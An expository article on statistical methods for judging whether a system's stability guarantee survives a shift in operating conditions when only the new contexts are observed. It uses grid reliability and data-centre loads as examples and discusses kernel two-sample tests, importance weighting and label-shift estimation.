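# Testing whether a stability guarantee survives a change of environment when only the new contexts are observed

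## The problem: a guarantee from one environment and contexts from another

A stability guarantee is a claim that a physical system, such as a power grid, rarely leaves its permitted operating limits. Engineers establish the guarantee by analysing the system or watching it run under particular conditions, such as a certain pattern of loads, weather or external forces. When the conditions change, the guarantee may no longer hold. The direct way to check is to run the system under the new conditions and count how often it fails, but sometimes engineers cannot do this in time. They can then observe the new conditions but not how the system behaves under them, and must judge from the conditions alone whether the guarantee still holds. This is a problem in statistical hypothesis testing, with links to control theory and machine learning.

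Power grids are a current example, because operators have long experience of how a grid with ordinary customers rides through a fault, and large data centres are now changing the mix of customers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, forecast in its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW over ten years, up from 132 GW in the 2024 edition. The American Public Power Association, a trade body, reports that new data centres account for most of the increase. NERC's May 2026 alert about such loads, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, reports that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads, in contrast to their "robust historical experience" with traditional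 ones.

The information available to planners is mostly a description of the load. In the alert, NERC asks them to collect each facility's expected minimum and maximum consumption by season, its build-out schedule, how fast its demand can ramp up or down, and what kind of computing it will do. Planners can get these forecasts before the facility is built, but they can record how the grid responds to a fault with that load connected only once the facility is running and a fault occurs. NERC asks transmission owners to install fault recorders to capture these responses, though none of the actions in the alert is mandatory.

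The new loads have already surprised operators once. On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America, and the line's automatic attempts to reconnect led to a total of six short faults in 82 seconds. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, reports that about 1,500 MW of data-centre load switched itself to backup power. Most of that load disconnected at the third voltage dip, because many facilities had controls that count disturbances and disconnect after a set number, typically three within a minute. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and voltage at 7% above nominal. Neither endangered the grid, though operators had to switch out equipment to bring the voltage back to its normal range. *Large Load Risk*, from Texas RE, the regional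 reliability body for Texas, describes a similar event in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026 involving roughly 3,000 MW. Two events are too few to generalize from, and these two probably drew attention because they were large.

### Contexts, trajectories and violations

*Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines situations like this as a precise problem and proposes a method that tests the distribution of a learned code of the conditions. Its definitions start from a single run of the system.

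The **context**, X, is the set of external conditions of one run. For a grid it might hold the load profile, the output of wind and solar plants, and the list of lines in service. It stays fixed once the run starts. The **trajectory** is the path of the system's state over time in that run; a grid's state includes the rotor angles and frequencies of its generators. Two sets of equations connect context and trajectory:

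ds/dt = f(s, a; X)

0 = g(s, a; X)

Here s is the state and f gives its rate of change. The extra variables a have no dynamics of their own, but must satisfy the constraint g = 0 at each instant, as the voltages in a network must always balance the power flowing through it. Such a system is called differential-algebraic. Both f and g depend on physical parameters that are fixed but unknown. The equations have exactly one solution for each context, so the trajectory is random only because the context is drawn at random.

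To decide whether a run has gone wrong, the user picks a measure of how far the trajectory strayed, such as the largest absolute value of the state between time 0 and time T, which Zheng and colleagues write as η (eta). The user also picks a limit τ (tau). If η exceeds τ, the run is a **violation** and y = 1; otherwise y = 0. The result depends on both choices. For example, the July 2024 event counts as stable if the limit is set where voltage starts to endanger the grid, but as a violation if the limit is set at the edge of the normal operating range.

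A distribution of contexts then has a **violation rate**, the probability that a context drawn from it leads to a violation. The **baseline domain**, P0, is the distribution under which engineers verified stability, and p0 is its violation rate. The **new domain**, P1, is the distribution from which contexts now arrive, with rate p1. The **tolerance**, α (alpha), is the largest violation rate that still counts as stable. The system is stable under a distribution P if

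Prob(η > τ) ≤ α, when X comes from P,

and the **safe regime** is the set of all distributions P for which this holds.

The failure rate is an average over contexts, so it can be low even if runs fail often in some of them. Suppose one context in ten is a hot evening, when 40% of runs fail, and 5% of runs fail in the other contexts. The overall rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. With a tolerance of 10%, this distribution belongs to the safe regime, hot evenings included. An engineer who wants to assess hot evenings separately has to define them as a separate domain.

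The same description fits slower systems. Zheng and colleagues give the example of corroding or cracking metal, where the context is humidity, temperature, salinity and load cycles, and the trajectory is the depth of damage over time. Learning the trajectory under a new climate would take long monitoring or destructive testing.

"Stability" as defined above differs from Lyapunov stability, the notion most associated with the word. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if the system stays as close to it as one likes, for all future time, provided it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it in the end. Both are properties of one equilibrium under one set of conditions, with no probabilities and no time limit. The definition above covers a distribution of conditions, a fixed stretch of time and a fixed limit, and it allows a fraction α of runs to fail. Neither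 kind of stability implies the other. A damped pendulum has an asymptotically stable rest position, but a hard enough push will swing it past any angle chosen as τ. A state that starts at 0.1 and grows by 1% per second is unstable in Lyapunov's sense, but it reaches only about 0.11 after ten seconds, so with T = 10 and τ = 1 the run is not a violation. Zheng and colleagues explicitly say that their definition does not assert asymptotic stability.

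### How observed runs earn a guarantee

In the baseline domain engineers have trajectories, so they can count. Suppose they run the system n times, each time with a fresh context drawn independently from P0, and see no violation at all. If the true rate were p, a single run would stay within the limit with probability 1 − p, and all n runs would do so with probability (1 − p)^n. A high rate makes a clean record unlikely. To rule out a rate of p or more at 95% confidence, the engineers need enough runs that the clean record would have had at most a 5% chance:

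(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The right-hand side is 28.4 for p = 10%, 58.4 for 5% and 298.1 for 1%. Rounding these up, we need 29, 59 or 299 runs with zero violations to show a violation rate below 10%, 5% or 1%, respectively. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n ≈ 3/p.

The 95% describes the procedure. If the rate is 10% or more, at most one in twenty sets of 29 runs will come out clean and mislead the engineers. The 95% does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 10%. To conclude that, the engineers would need a prior opinion about the rate.

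Requiring zero violations can also reject a system that is safe enough. If the true violation rate is 5% and the tolerance is 10%, the chance of 29 runs without a violation is 0.95^29, or about 23%, so the system would fail the test more than three times in four. Engineers can allow some violations if they collect more runs. By the same reasoning, with the binomial probabilities of one or two violations added in, 46 runs with at most one violation, or 61 with at most two, are evidence for a rate below 10%.

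*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys a related technique for autonomous systems. Conformal prediction uses the scores of earlier runs to bound the score of the next run, where the score here is η, the size of the excursion. With K earlier runs and an allowed failure probability δ, the bound is the pth smallest earlier score, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. For δ = 10% and K = 9, the bound is the largest of the nine scores, and the next run stays within it with probability at least 90%. This takes nine runs rather than 29, but the guarantee is weaker because the 90% is an average over all the sets of nine runs that the engineers might have collected. If scores vary continuously, there is a 0.9^9, or about 39%, chance that their own nine runs give a bound that the next run has more than a 10% probability of exceeding.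 With the 29 runs, that chance is below 5%.

Both arguments depend on how the runs were generated. Lindemann and colleagues require earlier and future scores to be independent draws from one distribution, or at least exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The zero-violation count requires independent draws from P0. Twenty-nine consecutive hours on a grid meet neither requirement, because each hour of a mild afternoon resembles the next.

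The guarantee also does not extend beyond P0. Let V be the set of contexts that lead to a violation. The baseline runs show only that P0 puts little probability on V. A new distribution may put any probability on V, from zero to one, even if V and the system do not change. From twenty-nine clean runs in spring, a grid operator can infer that spring conditions seldom fall in V, but not how often conditions will do so in a summer with new data centres.

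### The test and its two errors

The operator now receives contexts from P1 and has to choose between two hypotheses:

- null hypothesis: P1 belongs to the safe regime, so p1 ≤ α;
- alternative: P1 does not belong to it, so p1 > α.

Rejecting the null means raising an alarm. The null is **composite** because it covers every distribution in the safe regime, including many that look nothing like the baseline. A **point null** would be the narrower hypothesis that P1 equals P0, and a test of that hypothesis can correctly reject it when conditions have improved.

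The test makes a **Type I error**, or false alarm, if it reports an instability when p1 ≤ α, and a **Type II error** if it fails to report one when p1 > α. Its **power** is the probability that it detects an instability when there is one, which equals one minus the probability of a Type II error. The **test level**, β (beta), is the largest allowed probability of a false alarm. A valid test keeps the false alarm probability at or below β for every distribution in the safe regime, including those on the boundary, where p1 = α.

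Here α is the fraction of runs the system is allowed to fail, and β is the level of the test, which limits the probability of a false alarm when the system is safe. Many statistics textbooks use α for the test level and β for the probability of a Type II error. If α is 10%, one run in ten may fail. If β is 10%, an operator who tests every week for a year, with conditions safe throughout, should expect up to about five false alarms. Lowering β to 1% makes false alarms rarer, but it does not make the system safer or the requirement stricter. Zheng and colleagues set both numbers to 0.1 in their simulated systems, which makes them easy to confuse.

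The burden of proof is also reversed. When the engineers verified the baseline, they presumed that the rate was too high until a clean record made this implausible, but in the new domain they presume safety until the contexts give evidence against it.

If the new trajectories were available, the operator could test the guarantee by counting violations. With 100 runs in the new domain, α = 10%, β = 10% and a true violation rate of exactly 10%, the probability of 14 or more violations is 12.4%, which is above the allowed level, and the probability of 15 or more is 7.3%. The operator would therefore raise the alarm at 15. In the actual problem, only the new contexts are observed, so the operator can't count violations unless it is feasible to simulate the new runs.

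| | Baseline domain, P0 | New domain, P1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts | n observed | m observed |
| Trajectories | n observed, one per context | none |
| Violations | computed from the trajectories | unknown |
| Violation rate | estimated; at most α | unknown, and the thing to judge |

The user chooses the measure η, the limit τ, the time horizon, α and β. The equations f and g, their physical parameters, and the safe regime that depends on them are unknown in both domains. Baseline trajectories show which of the n baseline contexts lead to violations, but they don't directly show what happens at a context unlike any of those.

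The system itself is assumed not to change between the domains, so any given context would lead to the same trajectory in either. Statisticians call this **covariate shift**, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but each input still leads to the same outcome. This is a demanding assumption for a grid. In the July 2024 event, the response of the load depended on the design of the backup supply. According to NERC's review, battery systems typically return the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers, whereas flywheel-and-diesel units usually keep it off until someone reconnects it by hand. Two facilities with identical load forecasts can therefore lead to different grid trajectories. If the context records megawatts but not protection settings, a new data centre changes the system as well as the context distribution, and the problem as stated no longer applies. X would have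 to include these settings, which are among the data that NERC asks planners to obtain in its 2026 alert.

### A running example

A system whose context is a single number X shows most of the difficulties. X could be the peak load on a line, measured in standard deviations from its usual level. The baseline contexts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and a run is a violation exactly when X exceeds 1.645. This happens with probability 5% in the baseline, so p0 = 5%. The tolerance is α = 10%. The operator does not know the threshold 1.645; the example specifies it so that the right answer can be worked out by hand.

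Now let the mean of the contexts move by an amount μ while the spread stays the same. The violation rate becomes

p1 = 1 − Φ(1.645 − μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The rate reaches 10% when 1.645 − μ = 1.282, at a shift of about +0.36. A shift of −1 lowers it to 0.4%. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the probability of an alarm for an operator who could see 100 new trajectories and apply the rule of 15 violations.

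| Shift of the mean | Violation rate p1 | In the safe regime? | Alarm from 100 new trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | yes | below 0.1% |
| 0 | 5% | yes | below 0.1% |
| +0.36 | 10% | yes, at the edge | 7% |
| +0.47 | 12% | no | 22% |
| +0.80 | 20% | no | 92% |
| +1 | 26% | no | above 99% |

Even when every trajectory is observed, 100 runs are usually too few to detect a rate of 12%. Any method that uses only the contexts should be judged with that limit in mind.

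Among normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the safe regime in this example contains every downward shift of the mean but upward shifts only up to 0.36. The rate also reaches 10% if the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.28.

The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its harm. Suppose the operator sees a single context, equally likely to come from the old distribution or the new one, and has to guess which it came from. The best guess is right 57% of the time after a shift of +0.36, which uses up the system's whole tolerance, and 69% of the time after a shift of −1, which makes the system safer.

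## 2010 to 2020: detecting a change in the inputs, and inferring failures from it

The simplest use of the new contexts is to compare them with the baseline contexts in a **two-sample test**. If both samples could plausibly have come from one distribution, the operator has no evidence that conditions have changed and little reason to doubt the guarantee. Statisticians have long had good tests for a single measured quantity, but a grid context may hold hundreds of quantities that vary together, so a useful test has to work on whole vectors.

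### Comparing two samples with a kernel

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, built a test of this type on a **kernel**, a function that measures how similar two contexts are. A popular choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The similarity of two contexts is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The width ℓ determines how fast it falls. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) follows a common rule of thumb and sets the width to the median distance between all pairs of observations.

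The **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) combines these similarities into a distance between two distributions. Let x and x′ be independent draws from P0, and z and z′ independent draws from P1. Then

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(x, z),

where E stands for the average over draws. The first two terms are the average similarities within each domain and the last is twice the average similarity between the domains. If P0 and P1 are equal, all three averages agree and the MMD is zero. To estimate it, the operator replaces each E by an average over the observed pairs.

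The name comes from an equivalent definition based on the means of smooth functions of the context. The MMD is the largest difference between the two domains in the mean of any function in a certain class. Gretton and colleagues explain that the class of all bounded continuous functions would distinguish any two distributions but is too rich for finite samples, because a wiggly enough function can separate any two samples that share no point. The Gaussian kernel gives a smaller class that makes the MMD possible to estimate from data, yet is still large enough that the MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. A second-degree polynomial kernel compares only means and variances, so it would miss a change that could matter a great deal for stability, such as one that makes extreme loads more common but leaves the mean and variance the same.

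An estimated MMD is almost never zero, so the operator needs a threshold. Gretton and colleagues derive two thresholds from general bounds, which hold for all distributions but make the test conservative, and a third from the statistic's behaviour in large samples. According to *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, many users prefer to set the threshold by resampling the data, despite the computation this takes. In a **permutation test**, the operator pools the two samples, divides them again at random, and recomputes the MMD.

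Suppose the baseline contexts are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the new ones are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and ℓ = 1. The average similarity is 0.79 within each group and 0.20 between them, so the estimated MMD² is 0.79 + 0.79 − 2 × 0.20, or about 1.19. There are ten ways to divide the six numbers into two groups of three, and the nine other than the observed division give estimates of at most 0.08. If all six contexts came from one distribution, each division would be equally likely, so the probability of observing the most extreme one would be 1 in 10. This p-value is just low enough to raise an alarm at a test level β of 10%. Two groups of 100 allow more than 10^58 divisions, so software draws perhaps 999 of them at random and raises the alarm if the real value ranks among the top 100 of the resulting 1,000.

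When P1 equals P0, this procedure keeps the false alarm probability at or below β for any sample size and any distribution, provided the draws are exchangeable. Consecutive hours on a grid are not exchangeable, because neighbouring hours resemble each other. Shuffling destroys that resemblance, so the test can flag an ordinary mild week as a change.

### *Failing Loudly*: reduce first, then test

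Tests on whole vectors lose power when most coordinates are irrelevant. In the running example, a shift of +0.47 raises the violation rate to 12%. With 100 contexts from each domain, a test of the difference in means at β = 10% detects this shift about 95% of the time. If the contexts also have 99 independent coordinates that do not change, the corresponding test on all 100 coordinates detects it only about 30% of the time, because the unchanged coordinates add noise.

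A natural response is to compress the inputs before testing them. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared several ways of doing this on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). They altered the new images by, for example, adding noise, rotating and shifting them, removing part of one class, or making adversarial changes designed to mislead a classifier. They also varied the strength of the change, the fraction of images affected, and the number of new images, from 10 to 10,000. They tested at the 5% level and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

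Their compression methods included principal components, random projections, and autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from that vector. They also trained a classifier to recognize the objects in the baseline images and used its output probabilities as the short vector. They then applied either the MMD test to the whole vector or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each coordinate. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To limit false alarms across K coordinates, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the test level by K.

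The table gives the share of simulated changes that four of the combinations detected.

| Input to the test | Test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels | one per coordinate | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier probabilities | one per coordinate | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

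The classifier's probabilities did best overall, even though the classifier was not trained to detect changes. This suggests that a compression trained on outcomes retains much of the information needed to detect a change. With 100 images, the per-coordinate tests on these probabilities found 82% of the large changes but only 14% of the small ones. The rate was 25% when a change affected a tenth of the images and 64% when it affected all of them. The experiments used five splits per setting, so modest differences between methods may well be noise.

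Compression also has a drawback that these averages do not capture. It maps many inputs to the same short vector, so the inputs can change while the distribution of the vector stays the same, and then no test on the vector can detect the change. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture that such cases are rare unless someone constructs them on purpose. The conjecture is plausible for images, but an operator who treats the lack of a detected change as evidence of safety would want stronger evidence for it.

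Two of their results are more relevant to stability than the detection rates. In one, objects were turned by 0 to 175 degrees in the baseline images and by 180 to 355 degrees in the new ones. The tests detected the change, yet the classifier remained as accurate as before. In the other, the tests found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers generally treat as random draws from one source. The difference was harmless, since the sixes in the two sets only slant slightly differently, but the p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10^−10, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10^−5.

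To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish new images from baseline ones. They took the images it rated most likely to be new and compared the original classifier's predictions on them with the true labels. This requires some true labels from the new domain, though far fewer than labeling the full set would. The equivalent for a grid would be to simulate the trajectories of the most unusual new contexts, which is sensible when engineers can do it, but this report concerns cases where they can't.

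### A change is not a failure

All these tests share the point null P1 = P0, which *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) still calls the standard null hypothesis of the MMD test. The operator's null hypothesis, however, is the composite one. Zheng and colleagues point out that the baseline domain is only one member of the safe regime. A test of the point null limits false alarms for the baseline but not for the other safe domains.

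For the running example, the table gives the probability that a two-sided test of the difference in means raises an alarm at β = 10%, with equal numbers of contexts from both domains and a known standard deviation of 1. An MMD test has somewhat less power against a pure shift in the mean, but the pattern is the same.

| Shift of the mean | Violation rate p1 | In the safe regime? | Alarm, 100 contexts per domain | Alarm, 1,000 per domain |
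|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | yes | above 99% | above 99% |
| 0 | 5% | yes | 10% | 10% |
| +0.1 | 6% | yes | 18% | 72% |
| +0.36 | 10% | yes, at the edge | 82% | above 99% |
| +0.47 | 12% | no | 95% | above 99% |
| +1 | 26% | no | above 99% | above 99% |

After a shift of −1, the system is more than ten times safer than before, but the test raises an alarm with probability near one. The alarm correctly rejects P1 = P0, since the distributions differ. If the test is used to check stability, however, the alarm is a Type I error, and the operator had allowed a Type I error rate of only 10%.

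More data makes false alarms more likely. At a shift of +0.1, well within the system's tolerance, the probability of a false alarm rises from 18% to 72% as the samples grow from 100 to 1,000. No real environment matches its predecessor exactly, so an operator who collects enough contexts will get an alarm every time.

Raising the threshold to ignore small distances does not help either. With ℓ = 1, the true MMD² between the baseline and a normal distribution shifted by μ is 1.155 × (1 − exp(−μ²/6)). This depends only on μ², so shifts of −1 and +1 both give 0.177. A threshold high enough to accept the harmless shift also accepts the one that leads to a 26% violation rate. To separate them, the distance would have to depend on the direction of the shift. The operator can learn which direction is dangerous only from the baseline trajectories, which this kind of test does not use.

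### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

Machine learning researchers call a closely related problem **domain adaptation**. A learner has examples with known outcomes, or labels, from one domain and unlabelled examples from another, and has to predict the labels in the second. In the stability problem, the label of a context is y.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions are enough for a learner to succeed. They considered three:

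- covariate shift, meaning that any given input leads to the same outcome in both domains;
- similar inputs, meaning that the two input distributions give nearly the same probability to every region that the learner's classifiers could distinguish;
- a good common classifier, meaning that a single rule from the class under consideration has a low error in both domains.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) proved that no algorithm without labels from the new domain is guaranteed to succeed when covariate shift is combined with only one of two other conditions, similar inputs or a single classifier that is accurate in both domains. When both of those conditions hold, earlier error bounds do give a guarantee, and adding covariate shift does not improve the worst case. An operator can check from the contexts whether the inputs are similar, but would need new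 trajectories to check whether such a classifier exists.

One of their examples translates easily to stability. Suppose the baseline contexts are the numbers 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, up to 0.99, and every run is stable. The new contexts are 0.02, 0.04, up to 1.00, and every run is a violation. No context has two different outcomes, so covariate shift holds. The shares of baseline and new contexts that fall in any interval differ by at most 2 percentage points, and a finer grid makes the difference as small as one likes. An engineer would conclude from the baseline that all contexts are stable, and would be wrong about every new one.

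Physical systems seldom behave like this example. If loads of 0.49 and 0.51 are both harmless, then 0.50 usually is as well. But this inference assumes that the outcome varies smoothly enough with the context, and that assumption is weakest near a stability limit, where a small change in load can make the system unstable. The example also does not require the two sets of contexts to be disjoint. Ben-David and colleagues note that every missing point can be given a tiny probability without changing the conclusion.

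They also observe that when there are many more possible inputs than observations, as in most real contexts, the same input will rarely occur in both samples. The covariate shift assumption is then consistent with any data, so it cannot be refuted and adds little. Ben-David and Urner later found, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that even under very strong assumptions the total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also found, though, that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled.

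The operator needs only the violation rate, not a correct prediction for each context. In the interleaved example, estimating that rate is no easier than predicting each context, because the baseline runs are compatible with both a new rate of 0% and one of 100%. The operator therefore has to assume something that links the two domains, and there are two classic choices in the literature.

### Covariate shift: weighting the baseline runs

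Under covariate shift, the operator can re-use the baseline trajectories by giving more weight to contexts that have become more common. Recall the system that fails in 40% of runs on hot evenings and in 5% of runs otherwise. Suppose the engineers recorded 1,000 baseline runs: 100 on hot evenings, with 40 violations, and 900 at other times, with 45. Now hot evenings make up 30% of contexts rather than 10%. Each hot evening in the record should count three times, and each other run 0.7/0.9, or 0.78 times. The new rate is then

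(40 × 3 + 45 × 0.78) / 1,000 = 15.5%,

well above a tolerance of 10%. Nobody had to observe a new trajectory.

The general formula replaces the two categories with a weight for each context, the ratio of its probability density in the new domain to its density in the baseline:

p1 = E₀[w(X) y(X)], with w(x) = P1(x) / P0(x),

where E₀ is the average over baseline runs. To see why it holds, write the new violation rate as the sum of P1(x) y(x) over all contexts, then multiply and divide each term by P0(x). In the running example, w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2). For μ = +1, a context at 2 counts 4.5 times and a context at −1 only 0.22 times, and the weighted average comes to 26%. For μ = −1 it comes to 0.4%. Unlike a two-sample test, the formula separates the harmful shift from the harmless one.

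In the stability problem, the context fixes the trajectory, so covariate shift holds automatically as long as the physics stays the same. But as Ben-David's example shows, covariate shift isn't enough to infer outcomes in contexts that the baseline never contained. The formula therefore also requires **overlapping support**, which means that P0 must put some probability wherever P1 does. If a new data centre creates load patterns that don't appear in the record, there are no recorded examples of them to weight.

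Even with overlap, weighting can fail for lack of data. If all baseline runs were stable, every y is 0, so the weighted average is 0 whatever the weights. The 29 clean runs behind the guarantee would therefore give an estimated violation rate of 0% in any new environment.

The estimate becomes informative with more runs, but it gets worse quickly as the domains move apart, because a few runs end up with most of the weight. A standard way to measure this loss of information is the **effective sample size**, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted runs that would be about as informative. For two normal distributions with the same spread and means μ standard deviations apart, the average of w² over the baseline is exp(μ²), so n runs have an effective sample size of about n / exp(μ²).

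| Distance between the means | What 5,000 baseline runs are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3,890 |
| 1 | about 1,840 |
| 2 | about 92 |
| 3 | less than one |

When a context has many independent coordinates, their squared shifts add up. If each of 16 quantities moves by half a standard deviation, a shift hardly noticeable in any one of them, μ² is 16 × 0.25 = 4, and 5,000 runs are equivalent to 92.

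The effective sample size is a rule of thumb that ignores the direction of the shift. In the running example with 5,000 runs, the weighted average is around 26% with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points for a shift of +1, but around 0.4% with a standard error of only 0.03 points for a shift of −1. Under the −1 shift, the violating contexts all have small weights, so their number in the sample barely affects the estimate. Harmful shifts put large weights on rare runs, so the estimates for them tend to be the least precise.

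A baseline record with no violations can still be used to bound the violation rate after a shift. If 299 baseline runs contain no violation, p0 is below 1% at 95% confidence. The operator does not know which contexts make up that 1%, but can assume the worst case, in which they are the contexts whose probability has grown by the largest factor. If the contexts follow a standard normal distribution whose mean rises by one standard deviation, these are the contexts above 2.33, and their new probability is 9.2%. A guarantee with a tolerance of 10% therefore still holds, narrowly. With 29 clean runs, which show only that p0 is below 10%, the worst-case rate is 39%. The calculation requires the true densities of both domains, but no assumption about where the violations lie.

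In practice nobody knows these densities, and estimating their ratio from samples of high-dimensional contexts is hard. Ben-David and colleagues studied a method that does not need the true ratio. It weights the labelled sample to resemble the unlabelled one on the regions that the classifiers can distinguish. They found pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, but the reweighting greatly improves the learner in one and greatly harms it in the other. The formula above still holds, because it uses the exact ratio and requires overlap. However, a good match between the weighted baseline and the new contexts is not evidence that the resulting violation rate is right.

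### Label shift: estimating the rate from a classifier's mistakes

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, assumed a different invariance. Under their assumption, **label shift**, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same and only the proportions of the classes change. Their example is a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In training, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, but some months later the model predicts it in 5% of patients. If an epidemic has started, the proportion of sick patients has changed, but the X-rays of sick patients presumably look like they did before, and so do those of healthy patients.

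Lipton and colleagues show that one can then infer the new proportions from any classifier with known error rates, even a poor one. The classifier's behaviour within each class carries over to the new domain. The share of new inputs that it assigns to class i must therefore be

q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j),

where ŷ is the predicted class, p refers to the baseline and q to the new domain. The baseline data give the conditional probabilities, and the unlabelled data give the left-hand side. What remains is a system of linear equations for the new proportions. In matrix form it reads μ = C w. Here μ holds the shares of the predictions in the new domain, and C is the confusion matrix, whose entries are the baseline probabilities of each combination of predicted and true class. The vector w holds the ratio of new to old proportion for each class. The solution is w = C⁻¹ μ.

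For stability there are two classes. Suppose a classifier that sees only the context flags 80% of violating runs and 10% of stable runs in the baseline, where p0 = 5%. The confusion matrix is:

| | Violation | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.040 | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
| Not flagged | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 |

In the new domain the classifier flags 24% of contexts. The two equations are

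0.040 w₁ + 0.095 w₀ = 0.24

0.010 w₁ + 0.855 w₀ = 0.76

with the solution w₁ = 4 and w₀ = 0.842. Violations are four times as common as before, so p1 = 4 × 5% = 20%. With only two classes there is a shortcut:

p1 = (share flagged − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%.

Simply counting flags would have given 24%, and in the baseline 13.5% rather than 5%.

Lipton and colleagues use the same relation to detect a shift. Under their assumptions, the class proportions have changed if and only if the distribution of predictions has changed, so a two-sample test on the predictions is enough. On MNIST, this test had more power than kernel tests on the raw images and came close to an ideal test that used the true labels. Rabanser and colleagues took the idea of testing a classifier's output from this work. The test still uses a point null of no change, so an operator who used it without modification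 would also get an alarm when violations became rarer.

A small modification turns it into a test of the safe regime. At a tolerance of 10%, the classifier above would flag 0.80 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 17% of contexts, so the operator can raise the alarm only when the flagged share is significantly *above* 17%. With 100 new contexts and β = 10%, the alarm requires at least 23 flags, and the false alarm probability at the edge of the safe regime is about 8%. If the true rate is 20%, this test detects it about 63% of the time, compared with 92% for 100 observed trajectories. The detection rate is lower because the classifier makes errors, provided that label shift holds and the two error rates are known exactly.

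The method also requires every class that occurs in the new domain to occur in the baseline. It therefore cannot work from a baseline without violations, because there is no way to know what share of violations the classifier would flag. It further requires an invertible confusion matrix, which for two classes means that the classifier flags violating and stable runs at different rates. If the two rates are close, the shortcut formula divides by a small number and magnifies the noise. With 100 new contexts and a true violation rate of 20%, the standard error is 6 percentage points for the classifier above, but about 41 points for one that flags 30% of violations and 20% of stable runs.

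Lipton and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n and 1/m, up to logarithmic factors, for n baseline and m new examples. The bound applies only if n exceeds 80 log(n) / σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. For a perfect classifier, σ is the proportion of the rarest class, so p0 = 5% requires more than 410,000 baseline runs. The estimator can be useful with far fewer runs, but the bound does not cover those cases.

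A more serious concern is that label shift may not describe physical systems. Lipton and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Schölkopf and others, associate label shift with problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift with problems where the inputs cause the label. A heavy load causes a grid to fail, so stability looks like a case of covariate shift. If the context alone determines y, label shift is also very restrictive. For the violation rate to rise from 5% to 20%, every violating context would have to become exactly four times as common, and every stable one 0.842 times as common.

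The running example does not meet this condition, because a shift of +1 moves the average stable context from −0.11 to +0.56, towards the limit. Suppose the operator's classifier flags every context above 1. In the baseline it flags all violations and 11.4% of stable runs. The table shows the label-shift estimate, without sampling error, when the mean moves.

| Shift of the mean | Share flagged | Label-shift estimate of p1 | True p1 |
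|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | −10% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 5% | 5% |
| +0.36 | 26% | 17% | 10% |
| +1 | 50% | 44% | 26% |

Unlike the MMD, the estimate moves in the right direction. But at the edge of the safe regime it is 17%, so with enough contexts the operator would raise a false alarm almost every time. The negative estimate in the first row shows that the assumption is false, because a proportion cannot be negative, but the estimates in the other rows give no sign of this.

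### Moving the assumption to a learned representation

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, relaxed the assumption. They apply a function g to the input and require invariance only for the result, Z = g(X). The representation Z satisfies **generalised label shift** if

P0(Z | y) = P1(Z | y) for each class y.

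In their illustration, the images of handwritten digits in two collections look quite different, but the contours of a given digit may look much the same in both. A context likewise contains many details that do not affect stability, and a good representation would discard them. The estimator of Lipton and colleagues can be used unchanged, as long as the classifier uses only Z.

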